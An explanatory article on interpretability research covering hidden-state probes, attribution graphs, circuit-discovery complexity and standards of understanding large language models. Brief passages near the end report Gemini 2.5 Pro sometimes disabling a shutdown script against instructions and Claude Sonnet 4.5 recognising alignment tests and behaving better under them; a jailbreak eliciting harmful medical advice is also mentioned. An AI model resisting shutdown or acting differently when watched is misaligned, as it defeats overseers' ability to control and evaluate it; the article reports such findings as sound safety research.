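A linear probe on the model's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures it had not seen in training. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between the model's own logits for YES and NO reached 0.887 without training a probe, which makes the probe's score weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it would be alone.

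The model always answered YES because this difference was positive for every conclusion. Suppose the difference is 4.2 and 3.6 for two valid conclusions, and 2.4 and 2.0 for two invalid ones. The model says YES to all four, but moving the dividing line from 0 to 3 would make all four answers correct. For the real model, moving the line to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy to 81.0%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mainly because it moved the average difference close to zero.

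| Measurement | 0.6B parameters | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the YES–NO logit difference | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy after moving the threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's largely because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's advantage over the logits shrank to about 0.01 in both larger models.

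To check how much of the probe's success came from logic, the researchers also removed the premises. A probe on the smallest model's states still reached an AUROC of 0.817, because many invalid conclusions sounded implausible on their own. Removing the premises had a much larger effect when an invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one in different roles, lowering the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592. The model had therefore computed something about whether the conclusion followed, but less than the overall score of 0.964 suggests.

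A second task removed all clues of this sort. The model read the moves of an ant on a grid and judged a statement about its final position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not show whether the statement was true. On paths of two or three steps, the probe scored 0.704 and the logits only 0.587. The hidden states therefore did contain information that the logits lacked, although even the probe was often wrong. On longer paths, both were close to chance, presumably because the model could not follow them.

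In most research on hidden knowledge, the model instead writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues tried this with the logic problems. They compared the probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. When they marked answers by matching keywords, the classifier scored 0.870 and the probes 0.856. When two other language models judged the answers more carefully, the classifier scored 0.947 and the probes 0.818 for the 4B model. Many wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, which could be identified without hidden states.

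The marking method also affected the results. Keyword matching marked 15.7% of answers as correct, while the strict judges marked 5.5% as correct. Because keywords are part of an answer's wording, a probe that detects wording can appear to detect correctness, even on new problems marked the same way.

### How much do hidden states add?

A hidden-state probe can beat one simple baseline without adding anything to all the other available information combined. To measure what hidden states add, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, started with a baseline that combined the prompt, the chosen answer, its wording and format, token probabilities, and the consistency of repeated answers. They then added a hidden-state probe's score and compared the results on the same test questions.

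In one task, two models had to recall identifiers from catalogues of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. All the figures in the table are AUROCs for detecting wrong answers.

| Model and task | Output and prompt | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
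|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains were statistically reliable. The gains on identifiers are tiny partly because the baseline score was already close to the maximum. An increase from 0.9889 to 0.9905 still removes about one in seven of the remaining ranking errors.

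A large gain from hidden states can be a sign of a weak baseline. The largest gain was measured against a baseline that included only the text of the option Llama had chosen, although Llama usually explained its choice. Adding Llama's full response raised the baseline's score to 0.7689 and reduced the gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387. When Li and colleagues removed token probabilities and repeated answers from the baseline, the gain from hidden states grew, but overall detection got worse.

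### A paper that reversed its conclusion

A weak baseline is also a concern in *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), which exists in two versions. The researchers gave five models questions with several possible answers and saved a hidden state for each answer. They used fifty labelled questions to find a direction, which was the average difference between the states for right and wrong answers. They then chose the answer whose state had the largest dot product with this direction.

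In this earlier version, the method was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than the models' own probabilities on science and general knowledge questions. The gap was 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with popular misconceptions. But the baseline picked the answer whose text had the highest probability under the model, which can penalise a correct answer for unusual wording. This baseline got only 35–44% of science questions right in the three smallest models.

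The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which contradicts the earlier version's claim that models hold more information about correctness than they use when answering. The earlier gains are therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge, especially because they were measured against a simple baseline.

The earlier gains may have been largest on TruthfulQA for at least two reasons. A model trained to predict text may assign high probability to a popular misconception even if it also represents the misconception as false. Or the direction may have captured a difference in wording between TruthfulQA's true and false answers, such as more cautious phrasing in the true ones. In the earlier version, the TruthfulQA direction was nearly at right angles to the other two in two of the models, and a direction from science questions did not work on TruthfulQA.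 Both findings fit either explanation, and a baseline that used only the wording would help decide between them.

The earlier version also shows that a direction can be consistent across questions without reliably identifying the right answer. When Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the state for a question with no answer, rather than the states for wrong answers, the resulting direction was several times more consistent from question to question. But in the three smallest models it identified the right answer less often than the probability baseline did, because it mostly represented the presence of an answer, whether right or wrong.

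### What a correctness probe may detect

A probe that predicts a model's errors may be detecting how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly from the hidden states produced by the question. In standard tests, probes on another model's states did about as well as probes on the model's own. The researchers suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right. Standard tests may therefore miss any knowledge about its correctness that only the model itself has, but they don't provide evidence of such knowledge.

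*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best prompt-based baseline, a difference within the noise. The paper contrasts correctness with refusal, which is produced by the model itself and so must be represented somewhere inside it. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model need not represent it.

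A model may instead represent whether it is recalling something. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish false answers with distinctive hidden states, which detectors can recognise, from false answers whose hidden states largely overlap with those of true answers, which standard detectors miss. For example, a model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia could be using a strong association in much the same way as when it correctly says that Paris is the capital of France. A probe for recall would then do well on many tests of truth but miss the most convincing errors.

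A model's hidden states can contain a judgement that its written answer does not reveal, as Qwen3-0.6B's 1,200 YES answers show. Much of that judgement is often available from the model's output probabilities too, though in some tasks hidden states add a modest amount of information beyond everything in the output. There is little evidence that models generally hold a record of the truth that only a probe can reach. Villuri and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the gap between hidden states and output in the largest current models is still unknown.

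## How much of the difficulty comes from scale?

Most models that researchers have studied in depth are small. Leading models are far larger, so their size may be one reason people understand them poorly.

### Counting the numbers

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example because its design is standard and its dimensions are public. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 126 layers, each with 53,248 neurons, and hidden states of 16,384 numbers. If we count one hidden state after each layer, the model computes 126 × 16,384 = 2,064,384 hidden-state values and 126 × 53,248 = 6,709,248 neuron activations for every token.

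| Model | Layers | Width | Hidden-state values per token | Neuron activations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 131,072 | 458,752 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 655,360 | 2,293,760 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 2,064,384 | 6,709,248 |

The parameters far outnumber both because most of them belong to matrices. A matrix that connects 16,384 numbers to 53,248 neurons has 872 million entries. Each gated feed-forward block has three matrices of this size, which add up to about 330 billion parameters over 126 layers.

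A model can have more parameters without having more hidden-state values. Kimi K3, one of the leading open-weight models of 2026, has more than a trillion parameters. But it has 93 layers and a width of 7,168, so if we count one vector per layer, it has 666,624 hidden-state values per token, about as many as Llama 3.1 70B.

Models with mixture-of-experts layers also use only some of their parameters at once. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters and 128 experts but uses only 17 billion parameters for any one token. Llama 3.1 405B has about as many parameters and uses all of them for every token. Explaining one of Maverick's predictions would therefore involve fewer neurons, but explaining the whole model would still require studying every expert and why the router chooses the ones it does.

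### Why the count is not the main obstacle

At two bytes each, the hidden-state values and neuron activations for one token of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 18 megabytes, which a computer can easily store and search. It is harder to work out how the parts interact on a given input, and whether a short description can replace a long list of parts.

Suppose a network has 30 parts, each either on or off. If each part adds a fixed amount to the output, 30 lines are enough to describe the network. If the effect of each part depends on all the others, a full description may need a line for every combination, or more than a billion lines. But a network whose parts interact can still have a short description. The 512 neurons in the modular addition network worked together, and a few lines of trigonometry describe what they computed.

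Language models could be closer to either case, depending on the behaviour. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 286,000 neurons for a typical token. Those neurons form about 40 billion pairs, but that count does not show how many of them matter.

### Tracing one answer

Researchers use attribution graphs to find which parts of a model interact on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For example, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

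The researchers begin by building a replacement model, in which more readable units do the work of the feed-forward neurons. These units are the features of a cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the sparse autoencoder reads hidden states and predicts what the feed-forward blocks will add to them:

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) h(l))

ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) a(1) + … + W_dec(l→l) a(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state at layer l, a(l) lists the activity of the features that read it, and ŷ(l) is the predicted output of that layer's feed-forward block. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Each feature can contribute to every later block, so one feature can replace a chain of nearly identical ones in successive layers. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active per token.

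For a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run.

With those values fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum, and the attribution graph shows its terms. The nodes are active features, input tokens, error nodes and possible outputs. The edge from node s to node t has the weight

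A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. Suppose a Texas feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A feature for naming capitals has an activity of 1 and a connection of 2, and an error node adds 0.5. The input to the "Austin" feature is then 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5, and Texas supplied more than half of it.

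Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the weights and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to one. They then put the results in a matrix M and add up the influence along paths of every length:

B = M + M² + M³ + …

M covers direct connections, M² covers paths with one node in between, and so on. Pruning removes the nodes with little total influence on the output. The table shows the effect on a graph for a prompt about an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining graph accounts for.

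| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A researcher then reads the texts that activate each remaining feature and combines similar features into groups called supernodes. In the Dallas graph, the Dallas group activates the Texas group, and the group for the word "capital" activates a group for naming capitals. The Texas group and the naming group both promote "Austin". The Dallas group also connects directly to "Austin", so the model appears to use both a two-step route and a shortcut.

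The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test the graph on Haiku itself. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming capitals hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming capitals, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. They also suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

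The changes in Haiku's answers are the best evidence that the graph is right. The changes in other features are weaker evidence, because the method holds the altered values fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that features before that layer change as expected. The tests also leave some doubt about the second step, because Haiku might answer "Austin" simply because both groups support it, as Nanda suggested for swaps made with the J-lens.

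The Dallas prompt is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the share could be quite different for ordinary text. With training, they could often spot a key mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic estimated a few hours of work for prompts of only tens of words, but a model's written reasoning can run to thousands of words.

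### What the graphs leave out

The method's largest gap is attention. It fixes the attention weights, so a graph can show that information moved from one position to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which does not explain why the model picked 1945. In further experiments, they found three features for correct answers that played a crucial role, but they had to look for them by hand.

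Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this four months later by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding the results to the graphs. An attention score is a dot product, so it can be split into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. But every feature at one position pairs with every feature at the other, so with 235 features at each, a single head could have about 55,000 pairs to consider.

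Other gaps come from the transcoder. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Graphs also omit inactive features, even though what suppressed them can matter. For instance, familiar names such as Michael Jordan switch off Haiku's features for being unable to answer a question. To find such features, the researchers had to compare prompts about known and unknown people.

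The replacement model may also work differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both, the effects one layer later were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. A graph may therefore be misleading about a long chain of steps even if it is accurate about neighbouring ones.

Each graph also explains only one prompt. To get a more general account, the researchers studied addition, where they could test every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that one route works out the last digit while others, in parallel, estimate the size of the sum. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the wrong last digit but is about the right size. Most connections between features made sense within this task, but even a task this narrow involved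 2,931 prominent features in the 18-layer model alone. Across all kinds of text, the connections were much harder to interpret, partly because of interference from superposition.

Since then, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) has made the method available for popular open-weight models. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended the work. Other researchers have built graphs from a model's own neurons, without the transcoder and its error nodes.

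### Finding the smallest circuit

A graph with 27 nodes is easier to read than one with 236, so researchers would benefit from a method that always finds the smallest part of a network that still produces a behaviour. They call such a part a circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that no method can do this efficiently for every network unless P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P equals NP.

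Adolfi and colleagues' basic problem is to determine whether a feed-forward network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, but a network with only 100 neurons has more than 10³⁰ possible circuits. They proved that the problem is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. It remains hard when the network's depth is limited, and the standard kinds of approximation also fail. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input belongs to a class of problems that is probably harder still.

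Easier versions of the problem exist, but they have weaker requirements. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. Component v₁ copies x₂, while v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁. Components v₄ and v₅ are 1 when the inputs differ, and v₆ is always 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. The output always equals x₂ because v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅.

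| Circuit | In what sense it is minimal |
|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | Removing v₁ breaks it, but other parts are unnecessary |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing any one part breaks it, but v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| v₂, v₄ | No smaller part of it works, but a smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
| v₁ | No working circuit is smaller |

A program that removes one component at a time can stop at the second circuit without finding that v₁ is enough. The first kind of circuit, which has at least one essential part, is quick to find. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated methods mostly find this kind, which would explain why the results often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

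These worst-case proofs rule out a method that is both fast and correct for every network, but a particular trained network could still be easy to analyze. Training may produce regularities that researchers can exploit, as they did with modular addition. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the mixed results of existing methods are evidence against it. Even an NP-complete problem can be manageable in practice. Researchers can translate the single-input problem into Boolean satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing programs often handle well.

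The smallest circuit is also not necessarily the easiest to understand, because a thousand neurons that all do the same thing are easier to explain than twenty that each do something different. The hardness results therefore limit one way of searching for explanations, not every way of understanding a model.

Hadad and colleagues found that guaranteeing a circuit's behavior takes much longer than testing it on samples. They looked for circuits in small image classifiers and checked whether each circuit's output stayed close to the full network's when the image varied slightly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a method that tested circuits on sample images took 0.23 seconds on average, but only 46.5% of its circuits had this property. A method that proved the property for the entire range of variation succeeded every time. Its circuits were only slightly larger (19.2 image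 filters on average instead of 16.5), but each took about 50 minutes to find. Such proofs are not yet practical for the largest models.

### Are larger models harder to read?

One recent result suggests that the hidden states of larger models are harder to read. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested language models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight in English. They trained linear probes to distinguish facts a model usually got right from facts it never got right, using only the hidden state at the end of the question. The best AUROC was 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B.

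The first drop may have little to do with size, because Llama and Gemma models also differ in their design and training data. Only the drop from 0.923 to 0.890 is within one model family, and it involves just two models. The probes also had different facts to classify. The 31B model knew 12.9% of the facts in Arabic, compared with 6.5% for the 12B model. If the larger model knows some of the additional facts only weakly, they would be harder to distinguish from unknown ones.

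Other results suggest that greater scale can make hidden states easier to understand. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, the probe did better on the two larger models than on the smallest. Ameisen and colleagues illustrated addition with Haiku rather than the 18-layer model because Haiku's patterns were clearer. Lindsey and colleagues found that features shared between languages were more common in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model.

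But Haiku was also harder to capture with a transcoder. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. Haiku's had three times as many features, with 235 active per token, but its error was still 21.7%.

These results are compatible if more capable models represent each concept more clearly but also represent many more concepts. Each feature would then be easier to interpret, but a complete description would be longer. The neuron counts fit this explanation, since larger Gemma 3 models needed more neurons per token, though these were a smaller share of their total. None of these comparisons includes the largest current models, so the trend could change at that size.

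### Can AI do the reading?

If a full description is too long for people to write, AI systems might write it instead. Goodfire's agents have already described individual neurons well enough to predict much of their strong activity. For attribution graphs, the slow part is labelling and grouping features.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated this part with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Their system is a fixed sequence of prompts, not an agent that decides what to investigate. GPT-5 mini describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest to those groups in batches, and finally merges or corrects the groups.

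The researchers compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs of Google's Gemma-2-2B. They had a language model describe each group, then tested whether a model could use the description to pick out a feature that belonged to the group, or texts that activated the group's features.

| Who made the groups | Picks the right feature | Picks the right texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
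| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The first test favours the automated groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them from the same kind of short descriptions that the test uses. On the second test, which uses texts that activate the features, people and GPT-5 mini did equally well.

Patel and colleagues also ran the system on 100 questions like the one about Dallas. In half of them, the intermediate step was a country instead of a state. The system found a group for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the right features were present but the system missed them, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely. Each of these graphs cost about $0.05 to annotate, while denser graphs with about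 585 features cost about $0.60 each.

This is a large saving over one or two hours of a researcher's time, but the task was easy to check because everyone knew which intermediate step to look for. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers had already found. People had similar trouble with arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the mistake because they could test every addition problem. Researchers can't test every relevant input for a feature related to, say, refusing requests.

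For a more open-ended search, Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was. They reviewed the ten most promising and judged two interesting. In one, Gemma continued the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and Gemma went on to write "of the Flathead River". The river features might reflect a plan, but Patel and colleagues did not test this by changing those features.

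The system also does not account for how the features in a graph connect. Two other automated methods use more information about what features do. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works with neurons. It measures how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributes to each possible output, then groups neurons with similar effects across many prompts and has language models describe the groups.

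A description's score is how well another model can use it to predict these contributions. When Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about state capitals, predictions from ADAG's descriptions of the inputs had an average correlation of 0.774 with the true values, compared with 0.779 for human labels. For outputs, the averages were 0.812 for ADAG and 0.648 for human labels. ADAG had an advantage because it wrote several descriptions of each group and kept the one that scored best. Its descriptions scored lower than the human labels for some groups, including the inputs of the group that promotes "Austin" (0.437 against 0.665).

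Arora and colleagues also used ADAG on a less familiar problem, a jailbreak that made the model give harmful medical advice. ADAG found groups of neurons that were responsible for the behaviour and that the researchers could use to steer it. A person still had to choose the prompts and the number of groups.

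## What does it mean to say that nobody fully understands these models?

Many of the people who make this claim build or study the models themselves. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company's interpretability team publishes its research, opens by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The page also lists dozens of the team's studies of how the models work, so the statement can only mean that this knowledge is far from complete.

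Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work." Amodei gives the example of a model summarising a financial document, where nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Amodei compares training to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, the water, the light and the trellis, but not the exact shape of the plant. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, writing that developers design the training process but not the mechanisms it produces. Their co-authors worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other organisations, so this is not just one company's view.

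Saying that nobody fully understands these models is different from saying that they are black boxes, though the two claims are often confused. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) describes a university talk in which the physicist Barak Shoshany asked who fully understands modern AI. The answer on the slide was that AIs are black boxes and that no one fully understands them. Henry accepts that no one fully understands them, but not that they are black boxes. People who can only send text to a commercial model and read its replies do face a black box, but anyone with the weights can look inside, even though they have not finished making sense of what they see.

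### Complete knowledge of every step

Anyone with a model's weights and code knows its architecture and can reproduce every arithmetic step, apart from small rounding differences. They can save every hidden state, change one number in any of them, and rerun the rest of the model. But they may still not know which concepts a state holds, which of those concepts later layers use, or what the model will do with a new input.

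Henry compares this with the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the network does. The comparison shows that incomplete understanding is normal in a young field. Language models are unusual, though, because researchers know every weight in an open model exactly, whereas a wiring diagram does not give the strength of each connection. Missing data therefore explains much less of the difficulty with models than with worms.

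In a footnote, Amodei makes a closer comparison, listing cellular automata among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. In the best-known one, Conway's Game of Life, every cell on a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Although these are the only rules, no method can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. People can still say useful things about particular patterns, such as that a "glider" of five live cells moves one square diagonally every four steps. Gliders aren't part of the rules, but knowing about them makes many predictions much easier.

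Researchers are looking for patterns in language models that, like gliders in Conway's Game of Life, recur in many situations and behave predictably. They can already predict a model's output for one prompt by running it, but this doesn't tell them what it will do with others. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Researchers need a description that covers many prompts at once to predict the model's behavior on more than a tiny fraction of them.

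### Five standards of understanding

People who disagree about whether anyone understands these models may simply have different standards in mind.

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Describing parts | Accurate labels for neurons, features or directions |
| Explaining one output | The steps from a particular prompt to a particular answer |
| Predicting behaviour | Correct forecasts for kinds of input that nobody has tried |
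| Rebuilding the computation | A readable version that performs as well as the model |
| Ruling a behaviour out | Good reason to believe that no input will produce it |

The small network that learned modular addition meets all five, whereas large language models are far from doing so. A trigonometric formula describes the small network's parts, explains its answers and predicts its answers to new pairs of numbers. The network performed better when researchers removed everything except the frequencies in the formula. Since there are only 12,769 pairs, anyone can rule out a particular mistake by trying them all.

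Researchers have made the most progress in describing the models' parts. Amodei wrote that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, out of perhaps a billion or more concepts in even a small model. The 30 million figure includes dead entries, and without them the largest dictionary for that model had about 12 million. Neurons at least form a finite list, and Cammarata estimates that about 90% of their poles in one open model have a single main function.

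Single outputs are harder to explain. Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But sometimes researchers can explain an output well enough without examining the model's internals. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems when it learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Google DeepMind's interpretability team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the team told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

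This explains the behaviour in terms of reasons and leaves out how the network weighed the two instructions. That may be enough to decide whether the model was resisting human control. But this kind of explanation relies on the model writing down what drives its behaviour, and recent models do this less reliably. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

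Sharkey and colleagues say that someone who understands a network should be able to predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. This standard is demanding, but there has been some progress towards it. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. However, those teams knew the model had a flaw, which nobody can assume about an ordinary model.

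### How good is a readable copy?

Attempts to rebuild a model's computation in readable form have lost much of the model's ability, as OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 did. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that using one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model perform no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A readable version of the whole network would need sparse autoencoders at many layers, which could reduce its ability further.

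Bushnaq thought many people missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale. The loss gets harder to reduce as it falls, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

The same caution applies to more recent results. Goodfire's pruning of weak neuron activations, for example, raised one model's loss by only 2.9%. Suppose that the model's loss depends on its training compute as follows:

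loss = 1.7 + 0.3 × C^(−0.15)

Here C is compute as a fraction of what the developers used, so C = 1 gives a loss of 2.0. An increase of 2.9% takes the loss to 2.058, which corresponds to C ≈ 0.31, so the pruned model would be about as good as one trained with a third of the compute. I chose these numbers only to show how large the effect could be, and a different curve would give a different answer. In a reply to Bushnaq, Neel Nanda pointed out that finding the right curve for a model is hard.

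Nobody can yet show that a large model will never behave in a given way. Ordinary tests cannot show this, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate was about 8% after researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's hidden states. Interpretability exposed a problem that the ordinary tests had missed, but a model that passed both kinds of test could still misbehave on some other input.

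Nanda does not expect researchers to meet this standard. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he sees no realistic world in which they understand enough of a model's complexities to give "robust guarantees". In 2025, Amodei stated a more modest goal for Anthropic. He wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which would still leave some undetected.

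### An explanation is only as general as its test inputs

testingthewaters asked which texts the neuron results were based on, worrying that an explanation checked only on ordinary text may fail where people most need it.

Goodfire's Colorado neuron occasionally responds to tornadoes, but if the test texts never mentioned tornadoes, the label "Colorado" would look perfect. Averages can also hide failures. Suppose that jailbreaks make up one in 10,000 test tokens, and that a simplified model matches the original except on those tokens, where its loss is twice as high. If the original model's loss is the same on every token, the simplified model's average loss is only 0.01% higher.

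Besides jailbreaks and unfamiliar patterns, testingthewaters suggests trying "glitch tokens" (rare vocabulary entries that make some models behave strangely) and documents that developers emphasised during training, such as a written constitution for the model.

Researchers cannot test an explanation on every input, which is a bigger problem for some explanations than for others. A label that summarises the texts on which a neuron was active gives little reason to expect the same pattern in other texts. There can be more reason to expect this when researchers know the mechanism. For example, the trigonometric formula for modular addition explains why the network should add new pairs of numbers correctly, and an induction head should complete a repeated name even if the name is new. Researchers still have to check that no other part of the network takes over on unfamiliar inputs.

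### What has changed since *Open Problems*

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. They find serious gaps in all three.

Sparse autoencoders were then the leading method for splitting hidden states into parts, called features. Rebuilding the hidden states from these features left large errors, and the method did not explain how the features were arranged relative to one another. Later studies have explained some of these arrangements, such as the curve along which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts. Using neurons as the parts avoids the rebuilding error but leaves researchers with a very large number of parts to interpret.

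Descriptions relied heavily on the texts that activated a part and gave too little information about its effects. In May 2026, Anthropic showed that a feature's connections to later features modestly improve predictions of whether changing it will affect an answer. The Jacobian lens also describes effects, but the original version gives equal weight to every position in a text, including some that add mostly noise. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts hidden states into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly means discarding the clusters that produce poor readouts. The new lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the old one. Anthropic also released *HeadVis* (2026), an interactive tool for studying the behaviour of attention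 heads, which labels for features and neurons do not cover.

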